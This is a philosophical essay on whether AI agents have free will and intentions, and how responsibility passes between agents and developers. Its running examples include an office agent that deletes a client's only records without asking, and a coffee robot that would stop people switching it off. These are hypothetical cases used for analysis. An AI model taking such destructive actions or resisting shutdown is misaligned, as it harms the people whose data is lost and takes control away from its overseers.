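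In *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, Wright (2022) argues against List's account using the example of a machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if the atom goes through and a green one if it doesn't. The machine is deterministic, but small differences between firings change which light comes on. On List's view, either light could come on at any given firing. But if a detector shows that an atom is on course to go through, it would be very odd to insist that the green light could still come on.

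Nobody has such a detector for human choices, but the developer of an AI agent may have something close to one. The developer could in principle work out the agent's next action in advance from the model's parameters, the exact prompt and the random numbers the model will use. This makes Wright's objection more vivid for AI agents than for people, but it doesn't give a reason to treat them differently, because if the objection succeeds, people in a deterministic world have no alternatives either.

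### What moral responsibility adds

Wright also objects that explaining behaviour is different from justifying blame. An anthropologist can explain an ancient ritual by describing what people believed about their gods, without showing that the ritual was justified. Similarly, a good theory of how agents choose may leave open whether anyone deserves blame for choosing badly. List replied that responsibility, like choice, belongs to the level of agents, not of physics. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the kind of choice we need to explain behaviour is enough for blame.

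List thinks that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. A responsible agent must also be a moral agent, which requires the capacity for moral thought. Great apes plausibly meet his three conditions for free will but largely lack this capacity.

In earlier work with Philip Pettit, List spelled out when we can hold an agent responsible. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies their three conditions to AI:

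- The agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad.
- It has the understanding and the evidence to judge the options morally.
- It has the control needed to choose between them.

Voyager probably fails the first condition, since very little in its game matters morally. The office agent that deleted the client records meets it, and may meet the second if it can recognize that destroying someone's only copy is wrong. Dai thinks the third condition is the main obstacle for many kinds of harm, because a system can represent a moral judgment without being able to act on it. For example, an office agent might judge that it ought to ask but have no function for asking.

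Martela also says that free will is not enough for responsibility. But Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, which announced his study, suggests that responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself", which sounds like the pie fallacy. Martela avoids the fallacy in his interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* He says that if a dog attacks a child, we blame the dog and train it to behave, but the owner is still responsible, and that a drone's developer likewise keeps the main responsibility. By List's standard, though, a dog isn't a moral agent, so "blaming" it can mean little more than correcting it.

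### The case that language models don't choose

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that systems like GPT-4 can't be morally responsible for anything. The argument has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express its commitments. Someone who deliberately deceives you is open to blame in a way that someone who hurts you during an epileptic seizure is not.
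2. To have commitments, an agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own. When people promise something, they understand what they have taken on and can later admit that they failed.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both the meaningful states and the ability to own their actions.

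Keshet illustrates the second premise with a thermometer. Its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so a thermometer that gives the wrong reading has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks the outputs of language models get their meaning in the same way. Treating a model as if it had beliefs may help us predict it, but doesn't make those beliefs meaningful to the model. The intermediate steps of a "reasoning" model don't make them meaningful to it either, because the model produces these steps by the same statistical process and doesn't recognize any of them as reasons.

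To produce text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a program then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours the most likely token. If "coal" has a probability of 0.6 and "pig" 0.4 at temperature 1, the probabilities become about 0.98 and 0.02 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 0, the program always picks "coal".

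Randomness does not give Voyager alternatives. Wang and colleagues set the language model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0.1 for choosing tasks and 0 for everything else. If randomness created alternatives, Voyager would have had them when it chose a task but not when it wrote code, and anyone could have made it freer by raising the temperature. As Keshet writes, "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship." List holds that free will requires neither unpredictability nor indeterministic code. Even *Free will as structured unpredictability*, which defines free will as a capacity for choice "beyond deterministic prediction", excludes mere randomness.

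But randomness doesn't rule out choice either. Someone who narrows a list of restaurants to two and then tosses a coin has still made a choice. Keshet's conclusion must therefore depend on the claim that language models have no meaningful states and own nothing they do, and that claim would apply equally to a model running at temperature 0.

### Who else the objection would exclude

Describing a language model as a mathematical function from inputs to probabilities doesn't show that it lacks meaningful states. Dennett, whom List quotes, describes a person as an assemblage of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If a complete mechanical description ruled out meaningful states, people couldn't have them either. Keshet accepts that such states may be physically realized, and so needs a further reason to hold that brains can have them and language models can't.

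One proposed reason is that models are trained to predict text, an objective that Keshet points out rewards statistical regularities and not truth. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whom List cites, answer that accurate beliefs might be very useful for predicting text, just as they are for getting from Prague to Toronto. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. *Interrogating artificial agency* notes that OpenAI further trained ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning with human feedback, which adjusts a model according to ratings of its own outputs. The models' training therefore consists of more than imitating text, though this doesn't show that they understand anything.

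Another proposed reason is that language models have no contact with the things their words refer to. Voyager is a partial counterexample. It reads only text, but when the game rejected its attempt to make an acacia axe, it changed its plan. In this it looks more like an agent correcting a mistake than like a broken thermometer. Keshet could reply that the error message was just more text. The question is then whether meaning requires a body and senses, or only a world in which the agent can turn out to be wrong.

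The claim about ownership is harder to test. Keshet says that a model may argue in one conversation that people should keep their promises and in another that they may break them, without being able to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves, but we expect them to respond when someone points it out. We could show a model both answers and see how it responds. If no response could count as owning a commitment, behaviour is irrelevant to the test, and it is unclear how we know that other people pass it. *Interrogating artificial agency* recommends looking at a system's architecture and behaviour together, which is more plausible.

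Keshet's conditions also seem to exclude corporations, which have no first-person perspective from which to own anything. Yet Keshet says that institutions, along with designers, deployers and users, remain responsible for language models. Unless Keshet means the people inside those institutions, an organization can be responsible without the first-person perspective that Keshet demands of a machine. List thinks that suitably organized groups arguably meet his three conditions.

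### Where the goals come from

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts List's three conditions as necessary but argues that they describe only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly. It adds two higher levels. *Strong free will* also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which the paper says requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. *Moral responsibility* further requires sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons. On this view, all current AI systems have only functional autonomy.

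Voyager chooses its own tasks, but Wang and colleagues wrote its overall goal of discovering new things into the prompt, and nothing in its design lets it decide that this goal is no longer worthwhile. The objection that Voyager is therefore not a free agent draws on Robert Kane's view that free agents must be the ultimate source of their own ends. But people get their first values from their genes and upbringing, and they revise some values only by relying on other values. List rejects any requirement that people control everything that formed their character, because nobody could meet it.

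The ability to revise goals is a more reasonable test, since most adults have it to some extent. Requiring guilt and pride is less convincing. Someone who feels neither can still plan a fraud, compare it with honest work and choose the fraud. *The Pragmatist Approach* cites experiments in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious, but the experiments measure what people believe about free will, not whether they are right.

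It also misreads List in places. It says he treats descriptions of agents as convenient summaries with no causal force, but his third condition requires that an agent's intentions make the difference to its actions.

The practical worry is that developers will say "the system decided, not us". This is a real danger, but we can address it without denying that AI agents choose, because a developer can be fully responsible for giving an agent a bad goal even if the agent makes choices.

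### A narrower set of tools

List says that agency, alternatives and control can each be richer or poorer, so judgments of free will may come in degrees. He gives no way to measure them. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Has Crossed a Philosophical Threshold*, Martela's study similarly treats AI agents' limited freedom over their overall purposes as different in degree from human freedom.

Different restrictions on Voyager would affect different conditions:

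| Change to Voyager | Intentional agency | Alternatives | Causal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the function for crafting | Same overall goal | Far fewer | Unchanged for the remaining actions |
| Remove error messages | Less accurate beliefs | Same | Weaker, since more plans fail |
| Assign tasks at random | It no longer sets its own tasks | Only the method is left to choose | Limited to the method |

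Wang and colleagues tried the last of these changes, and Voyager found 93% fewer items. When they removed the check on whether a task had succeeded, it found 73% fewer. These figures measure performance, so a 93% drop in items doesn't mean a 93% drop in free will. Counting the agent's options wouldn't measure free will either, because a hundred slightly different ways of mining coal give an agent little real choice.

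An agent needs at least two options to meet the condition on alternatives, which it can then meet to different degrees. Removing tools seldom leaves an AI agent with only one option, because it can usually choose not to act. An agent whose only tool is a delete function can still choose not to call it. The designer would have to remove that option too, for example by building a loop that rejects every reply except a deletion.

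A trained disposition may leave an agent's options intact. Martin Luther is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church. List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values. Someone who acts from compulsion, by contrast, fails List's conditions. An AI agent that almost never asks questions might resemble either. If it would ask when the records were valuable enough, it is like Luther, and asking remains one of its options. If it wouldn't ask however much was at stake, the training may have removed the option as effectively as deleting the function would have.

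## A bomb with two victims: intention and its degrees

An agent with plenty of options may still cause harm without meaning to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention with the same causal models they use for the degree of blameworthiness. In their theory, an agent can deserve blame for an unintended bad outcome but not praise for an unintended good one.

In one of their examples, Louis's cousin Rufus stands between him and an inheritance, so Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus is going to have lunch with Sibella. The bomb kills them both. Did Louis intend to kill Sibella?

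### Fixing the outcome

To test whether an agent intended an outcome, we suppose that the outcome the act would produce will occur whatever the agent does. If another option then becomes at least as good for the agent as the act, the outcome was a reason for the act.

Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he goes to jail. Sibella's death does not affect his utility. Suppose that planting the bomb gives him a 0.1 chance of going to jail. Planting it then has an expected utility of 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80, and not planting it has a utility of 0.

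Now suppose Rufus will die of a heart attack at lunch anyway. Planting the bomb is still worth 80, but not planting it is worth 100, because Louis gets what he wants without risking jail. He would leave the bomb at home, so he intended to kill Rufus. If we suppose instead that Sibella will die anyway, not planting the bomb is still worth 0, so Louis still plants it. By this test, he didn't intend to kill her.

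The simple test fails when Louis wants both of them dead. Suppose each death is worth 50 to him.

| Deaths that will happen anyway | Plant the bomb | Don't plant it | Louis's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 | Plant |
| Rufus's | 80 | 50 | Plant |
| Sibella's | 80 | 50 | Plant |
| Both | 80 | 100 | Don't plant |

Whichever death we fix, the other still gives Louis enough reason to plant the bomb. The simple test therefore implies that he intended neither death, which is absurd. With these utilities, the test fails whenever the chance of jail is below 1/4. Between 1/4 and 1/2, Louis needs both deaths to make the risk worthwhile, so he wouldn't plant the bomb if either were fixed. Above 1/2, he doesn't plant it at all.

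Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by looking for minimal sets of outcomes. Fixing every outcome in such a set makes another option at least as good as the act, but fixing only some of them doesn't. The agent intends to affect every outcome in the set. When Louis wants both people dead, their two deaths form a minimal set, so he intends both. When he wants only Rufus dead, fixing both deaths would also make another option at least as good, but fixing Rufus's death is enough. The pair is therefore not minimal, and Louis does not intend Sibella's death.

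This shows which outcomes an agent intended to affect, but not how it wanted them to turn out. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the agent intends whichever result it likes best among those it thinks possible.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object to this addition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They describe an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility when people watch them. It does best when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't influence whether that happens. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends this result and doesn't intend to keep users watching while they are awake, although it chose the videos for that purpose. Ward and colleagues count an outcome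 as intended only if the agent's decision causes it according to the agent's own model of the world.

Neither definition works well for the two assassins who are each certain that the other will kill the victim. Each assassin thinks the death will happen anyway, so holding it fixed changes nothing for him, and under either definition he can't intend it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Frankfurt's Jones intends to kill his victim even if he is certain that Black would otherwise make him do it, but this doesn't seem to follow from their definition. We can avoid the problem by adding a variable for whether the victim dies from the assassin's own bullet. If the assassin cares about this, for instance because he gets paid only for his own kills, then he intends the victim to die from his bullet.

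### Side effects and means

Ward and colleagues describe a man called Bob who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it or, in legal terms, didn't *directly* intend to. An almost certain side effect of something directly intended can still be *indirectly* intended. Hal Ashton, who drew up requirements for a legal definition of intent for algorithms, gives the example of someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. The passengers' deaths are murder even if the bomber would have been glad for them to survive.

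The formal definitions cover only direct intent. Under them, Sibella's death counts as unintended even if Louis was certain she would die, so a court that used them would need a separate rule for what he knew.

They do count means as intended. If fetching coffee requires a robot to get beans, run an espresso machine and stop people from switching the robot off, it intends each of these steps, because it would skip any step that was guaranteed to happen anyway.

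Whether a harm is a means or a side effect can depend on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, the agent can divert a trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the agent who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. Similarly, an office agent that deletes a folder to free up space may intend only to remove the folder from the server. If it knows that the folder holds the only copy of the records, removing the folder is harder to separate from losing the records.

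### When there is only one option

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define when an agent intends an *act*. The agent must have at least one alternative, and must expect at least as much utility from the act as from any alternative. People with epilepsy don't intend their seizures, because they can't do otherwise. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber realizes he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say he had no alternative at that moment, so he didn't intend to let go.

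According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whether someone with a gun to their head intends to do what the gunman demands depends on how we model their options. The victim doesn't intend the act if it is the only option we list, but does if we also list refusing and dying. In the second case, the threat may still be an excuse. Feinberg's distinction between compulsion and coercion thus becomes a choice for the modeller.

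The rule counts options but ignores how good they are. Suppose the office agent runs in a loop that rejects every reply except a deletion. Under the rule, the agent doesn't intend to delete the folder, because it has no other option. If the developer adds a command that wipes the whole server, the same deletion becomes intentional, although no sensible agent would use the new command. The rule should also count the options an agent believes it has rather than those it actually has, because intention depends on the agent's beliefs. Black left Jones no real alternative, but Jones plainly meant to do what he did.

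A restriction that leaves several options can still change what the agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine an agent who can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Each life saved adds 10 to the utility, and the effort of any rescue subtracts 1. Saving Tom and Jim would also ruin a pair of new shoes, which subtracts another 10.5. Saving George is therefore worth 9 and saving Tom and Jim 8.5, so the agent saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, the agent intends to save George. If we include the option of saving Tom and Jim, the agent also intends to keep the shoes clean, because it would have saved Tom and Jim if the shoes had been safe.

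The same thing happens in the office example. Suppose the agent assigns a disutility of 1 to asking, 4 to failed uploads, and 0 to losing the records. If it can ask but deletes the folder anyway, it intends both to save the uploads and to avoid interrupting anyone. If the developer removes the function for asking, the agent deletes the folder only to save the uploads. It still doesn't care about the records, but the wish to avoid interrupting anyone, one of its worse motives, no longer affects its choice.

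### Does intention come in degrees?

These definitions treat intention as something an agent either has or lacks. The law may seem to treat it as a scale, because American criminal codes commonly rank four mental states by how serious they make an offence. In Sibella's case they would be:

- **Purpose:** Louis wants her dead.
- **Knowledge:** he doesn't want her dead, but he is practically certain that the bomb will kill her.
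- **Recklessness:** he is aware of a substantial risk that she will be at the table and plants the bomb anyway.
- **Negligence:** he never considers who else might be at the table, although any reasonable person would.

This ladder ranks different states rather than degrees of a single state. Knowledge and recklessness differ mainly in how likely the person thinks the harm is, but purpose isn't just a belief that the harm is even more likely. If Louis shoots at Rufus in order to kill him, he acts with purpose even if he is so far away that he has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting him. A reckless driver may think a death more likely than that. Negligence depends on what the person should have noticed, so it isn't a low degree of awareness either.

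*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca 2023) supports this reading. It separates *causal* responsibility, which requires only that the agent brought the outcome about, from *informational* responsibility, which also requires knowledge, and *motivational* responsibility, which requires both knowledge and intention. Each category after the first adds a new condition rather than a greater degree of an earlier one. The categories come from Jan Broersen's analysis of the guilty states of mind in criminal law.

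The ladder's order usually seems right because it usually matches how little the person cares about the victim, but there are exceptions. A man who kills his dying wife at her request acts with purpose, yet he may care about her far more than someone who fires a gun into a crowd for fun cares about the people in it. Even if the ladder did measure lack of concern, it would be a scale of blame, and someone who knowingly causes a death would not "partly" intend it.

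Strength of commitment is a better candidate for a degree of intention. We could measure it by how much an agent would risk or sacrifice to reach its goal. If Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, he will plant the bomb as long as the chance of jail is below 1/2. If it is worth only 40, he will give up once the chance reaches 1/5. This is a real scale, but it measures how much Louis wants the death, and a half-hearted murderer who goes ahead still intends to kill.

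Probability of success affects how we use the word "intend". Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot, but it would be strange to say they intend to. The same goes for a surgeon whose operation has a 30% chance of curing a patient. But Ashton requires a legal definition to count even an unlikely result as intended, because otherwise people could freely attempt crimes that were likely to fail. Ashton's rule is better for judging responsibility. If Louis shoots at Rufus from far away and misses, he may deserve less punishment, but he meant to kill Rufus just as much as someone shooting from beside him would.

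Finally, an outcome can be a larger or smaller part of the reason for an act. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes. None of these reasons alone would be enough to make her give. Their definition counts all three outcomes as intended, and it would still do so if helping people mattered to her ten times as much as the tax deduction, although we would probably praise her more in that case.

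Each of these quantities can affect how much blame or praise an agent deserves, but intention works better as a threshold. The *evidence* for an intention also comes in degrees, and one measure was designed to quantify it for machines.

### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare an agent's behaviour with the best and worst it could have done to bring an event about. P(max) is the highest probability of the event that any allowed way of behaving would give, P(min) is the lowest, and P(agent) is the probability given how the agent actually behaves. The two measures are:

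agency = P(max) − P(min)

intention quotient = (P(agent) − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min))

Agency measures how much the agent could affect the event. The intention quotient runs from 0, for an agent that does all it can to avoid the event, to 1, for an agent that does all it can to bring it about. Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients over a sequence of moments, giving more weight to moments with more agency.

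They test the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. They require an agency of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. A quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intention, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. They leave out unrealistic ways of driving, such as stopping when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. The car's quotient is 0.73, but its agency is only 0.18, which is too low to draw a conclusion from the crash alone. They then vary the conditions, for example by removing the truck or making the road less slippery. With 21 scenarios, the quotient is 0.86 and the agency 0.52, which is enough evidence of intention. A second driver scores 0.53 and a third 0.14.

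In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) explains that the driver that scored 0.86 was programmed to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, the one that scored 0.53 ignored the pedestrian completely, and the one that scored 0.14 was cautious. Middling quotients might indicate recklessness or negligence, as Cano Córdoba suggests, but a clumsy driver that was trying to hit the pedestrian could also score 0.53. Cano Córdoba recognizes that poor training or competing goals can keep an intentional agent from the maximum score, but assumes that it will still come close.

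A restriction changes the quotient by changing what the agent could have done. Suppose the office agent asks before deleting the folder. As before, the records are lost with probability 0.9 if it deletes the folder without asking, 0.3 if it asks first, and 0.05 if it leaves the folder alone. With all three options, its agency is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, and its quotient for losing the records is (0.3 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 0.29.

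| Options | Agency | Quotient for asking | Result with the thresholds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.85 | 0.29 | Not enough evidence |
| Deleting without asking blocked | 0.25 | 1 | Not enough evidence |
| Leaving the folder alone blocked | 0.60 | 0 | Evidence against intention |

The agent does the same thing in every row, with the same risk to the records. Blocking the most dangerous option raises the agent's quotient to 1, because asking is now the riskiest thing it can do. We would conclude that the agent wanted to lose the records if its agency weren't so low. If we block every option but one, the agency is 0 and the quotient is undefined, since it would require dividing by zero. This fits Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule that an agent with only one option doesn't intend what it does.

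The quotient also fails to separate aims from side effects. If the bomb is certain to kill both people and neither will die without it, Louis's quotient is 1 for each death. Varying the scenario could separate the aim from the side effect. If Sibella has lunch elsewhere, Louis still puts the bomb at Rufus's table, and his quotient for her death falls to 0.

Cano Córdoba uses the quotient to define commitment. An agent is committed to a goal if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the goal is still achievable and not yet practically guaranteed. An agent can therefore give up on a hopeless goal and still count as committed.

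Because the method looks only at behaviour, it can't tell a mistaken agent from a malicious one. Cano Córdoba describes a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 km/h and speeds up in slow zones. The method's quotient suggests the car is speeding on purpose, although it is trying to keep to the limit. Cano Córdoba replies that for other road users the fault is equivalent to intentional speeding. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but not to blame it as if it had meant to speed.

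### Evidence about language models

Ward and colleagues turn their definition of intention into an experiment by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent changes its behaviour. They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. GPT-4 no longer hinted when the user mentioned a banana at the start, but it still did when the user mentioned an apple instead. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and didn't intend the user to say "apple". Ward and colleagues proved that the test matches their definition if the agent always chooses the best action, however the situation changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real language models meet these conditions only roughly.

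In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, and named it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, this means that GPT-4 had originally intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues give two explanations:

- GPT-4 didn't realize what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. It would then resemble a man who runs over a stranger on his way to murder his uncle, and finds that the stranger *was* his uncle. He didn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over.
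- GPT-4 knew all along, but naming the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.

GPT-4's replies fit both explanations, but only the second allows for an intention to teach the user. To choose between them, we need to know what the model believed. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) tests whether a single degree of belief, inferred from a model's outputs, can predict how the model responds to new prompts. For highly capable models, these predictions are accurate enough that Smolin considers it useful to describe the models as having beliefs.

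Researchers can also study what happens inside a model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an open-weight language model, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way to a goal on a grid. From the model's internal activity, they could recover a rough map of where it and the goal were, and plans for several moves ahead. Its moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence helps distinguish an agent that is pursuing its goal with a wrong map from one that isn't pursuing the goal.

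They also found behaviour that is harder to interpret. When they put a useless key on the grid, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. It may have wanted the key, or it may have expected to find a door. Giving it a key at the start would not show which, since it might ignore the second key in either case. Telling it more clearly that there were no doors would be a better test.

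*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that such problems are general and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticises, among others, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024), which scores an agent by how well we can predict its behaviour if we assume it pursues a given goal. A mouse heading for some cheese in a maze may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or just to stop being hungry, and its path fits all of these goals. If the maze has no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese may behave just like one wandering at random. With two mice, each one's choices may also depend on what it thinks the other will do.

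Experiments can rule out some of these goals, for example by replacing the cheese with another food, but there will always be finer distinctions left to test. These matter less for judging responsibility than Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion suggests. In the case of the office agent, we need to know whether it wanted the records gone, and we can test that by freeing up the space another way and seeing whether it still deletes the folder. We don't need to know whether it wanted to free up ten gigabytes or just to make a storage warning disappear.

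A deeper objection is that there may be no intention to find. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. It argues that even if a model's words can refer to things in the world, this wouldn't show that the model *means* to refer to them. The experiments can't refute this view, because they test only whether a model behaves and represents its surroundings as an agent with a given intention would. But such tests are enough to distinguish an AI agent that aims at a harm from one that causes it as a side effect, and a developer should respond differently to each.

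Restrictions make this evidence harder to get, because an agent with few options has few ways to show its aims. A developer can restore the missing options in a simulation. If the office agent asks about the folder as soon as it can, its earlier deletion probably didn't show indifference to the records.

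## Two factories: responsibility for limiting what another agent can do

When a developer removes some of an agent's options, the agent may deserve less blame for what it does next, but the developer can also be blamed for removing them. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) use a simple example to show how one party's choice can leave nobody responsible for a harm, and define a further kind of responsibility for such cases.

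Two factories, A and B, each hold 20 kg of a pollutant beside a river, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Each factory dumps either everything or nothing. Jiang and Naumov start from a strict reading of the principle of alternative possibilities, under which a factory is responsible for the death of the fish only if it could have guaranteed their survival, whatever the other factory did.

### Four combinations of choices

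Suppose the factories choose at the same moment.

- **Neither dumps.** The fish live.
- **Only A dumps.** A could have held back, but B might then have dumped, so A could not have guaranteed anything. B could not have saved the fish from A's 20 kg.
- **Only B dumps.** The same is true with the roles reversed.
- **Both dump.** Neither factory could have saved the fish alone.

So nobody is responsible in any of the three cases in which the fish die. This is odd when only A dumps, because B held back and the fish would have lived if A had too. A would be to blame under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score. If A thought there was a 0.4 chance that B would dump, A's dumping raised the risk from 0.4 to 1, which gives a score of 0.6 before costs. The score would be 0 only if A had been certain that B would dump, as in the case of the two assassins. Much of this gap in responsibility therefore comes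 from requiring a guarantee.

### Deciding in turn

Now suppose A decides first and B sees what A has done. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because it could have saved the fish by holding back too. If A dumps, B isn't responsible, because it can no longer save them. A isn't responsible either, because B might have dumped even if A had held back. The gap now covers only the two cases in which A dumps. "Give way" signs also fix an order, which leaves one driver able to avoid a collision and responsible if it happens.

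Although A isn't responsible for the death in these two cases, it could have prevented the gap. If A had held back, either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for killing them. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A *second-order responsible*. They compare A to a conference chair who never assigns a submitted paper to a reviewer. The chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible for the missing review.

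This doesn't help when the factories choose at the same moment. If A holds back, B may still dump, and that case is also in the gap. Neither factory can be sure of avoiding the gap, so there is no second-order responsibility. There is no higher-order responsibility either, for the same reason.

### Higher orders

The general definition covers any number of agents who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing all earlier choices:

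1. An agent is first-order responsible for a harm if, given what earlier agents had done, it had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever later agents did.
2. The harmful combinations in which nobody is first-order responsible form the first-order gap. An agent is second-order responsible if one of those combinations occurs and the agent had an action that would have avoided the whole gap, whatever later agents did.
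3. The combinations in which nobody is responsible at either order form the second-order gap, and so on. Degree *d* closes the gap if every harmful combination has someone responsible at order *d* or lower.

Suppose a factory C also has 20 kg and decides last.

| Who dumps | Who is responsible | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Only C | C | First |
| B but not A, whatever C does | B | Second |
| A, whatever B and C do | A | Third |

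The order of responsibility doesn't measure blame. A dumps the same 20 kg with the same effect as before, but C's presence changes A's responsibility from second-order to third-order. If B and C had only 10 kg each, A's responsibility would be second-order again.

Jiang and Naumov prove that with *n* agents, someone is always responsible for a harm at order *n* or lower, as long as some combination of choices avoids the harm. If everyone but the last agent follows such a combination and harm results, the last agent could have prevented it and is first-order responsible. If the last two agents depart from the combination and harm results, the earlier of them could have followed it. Then either no harm would have occurred or the last agent would have been responsible, so someone is responsible at order two or lower. We can repeat this argument back to the first agent, up to order *n*.

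A lower degree may be enough, but checking this can be very hard. The paper's main theorem is that deciding whether degree *d* closes the gap is "Π₂d₊₁-complete", where the subscript is 2*d* + 1. Problems in this class have 2*d* + 1 steps that alternate between "for every" and "there is", starting with "for every", and a complete problem is among the hardest in its class. For degree 1, the question is whether, *for every* harmful combination, *there is* an agent with an action that prevents the harm *for every* later choice. Each further degree adds two steps. Computer scientists generally expect that no efficient method solves all such problems.

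This result assumes a compact description of the decision process as a logical formula. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023), which introduced the hierarchy of gaps, gives a method that is efficient relative to the number of possible outcomes. But 30 factories with two choices each already have over a billion outcomes. A case with one developer and one agent is small enough to check by hand.

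### The developer as factory A

Suppose the office agent's developer is deciding whether to put it in a loop that accepts only deletion. For simplicity, assume that deleting the folder always loses the records and leaving it alone always saves them.

If the developer builds the loop, the agent can't save the records. The developer couldn't have guaranteed their survival by leaving it out, because the agent might have deleted the folder anyway. So neither the developer nor the agent is first-order responsible. But without the loop, the agent would have been responsible for any loss, so the developer is second-order responsible, like factory A. If the developer removes only the function for asking, the agent can still leave the folder alone. The agent then remains first-order responsible, so there is no responsibility gap.

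Most developers could also choose not to release the agent. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) describes a dean who can either make an unpopular decision or leave it to a committee that votes in secret. No committee member can guarantee either result, so none is responsible. The dean is responsible whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have decided the other way. Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone knows all earlier choices, a process has no responsibility gaps if and only if every way it can unfold includes a point where someone could have guaranteed either outcome.

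A developer who could have kept the agent off the server is similarly first-order responsible for the lost records. But a developer who left the agent every option and trained it well would be just as responsible in this sense, so we can't use the definition to explain what was wrong with the restriction.

It also assumes that the agent can be responsible. If it can't, leaving its options open doesn't ensure that anyone will be responsible, so the developer who builds the loop is no longer second-order responsible for the gap. That can't be right, because the agent's inability to bear blame doesn't excuse trapping it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) suggests that for now an artificial agent's responsibility should probably pass to its owner and manufacturer. If we model this by treating the agent's choices as the developer's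 own, the developer becomes responsible even for deletions that the developer couldn't have predicted.

Shi's other form of responsibility avoids this problem. An agent is responsible for *seeing to* an outcome if it could guarantee that outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last chance of any other outcome. The developer sees to the loss of the records by building the loop, whether or not the agent can be responsible. When the factories decide in turn, A sees to the death of the fish whenever it dumps, which matches the ordinary judgment that A killed them. But this form of responsibility doesn't cover a developer who only makes a loss more likely, since the agent could still have saved the records.

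### A second system that blocks the option

A second system can also make an agent's options useless. Jiang and Naumov discuss US states in which a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses first, and the prisoner is executed and later found to have been innocent. Neither is first-order responsible for the execution, because the governor couldn't overrule the board, and the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency when the governor might have refused. The board is second-order responsible, because if it had supported clemency, the governor would have been responsible for an execution. The board also saw to the execution in Shi's sense.

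A mail filter can have the same role as the board. Suppose the office agent's only safe option is to ask an employee, which works only if the filter lets the question through. If the filter's operator sets it to block all questions and the agent knows this, the agent is in the governor's position, and the operator is second-order responsible for the lost records.

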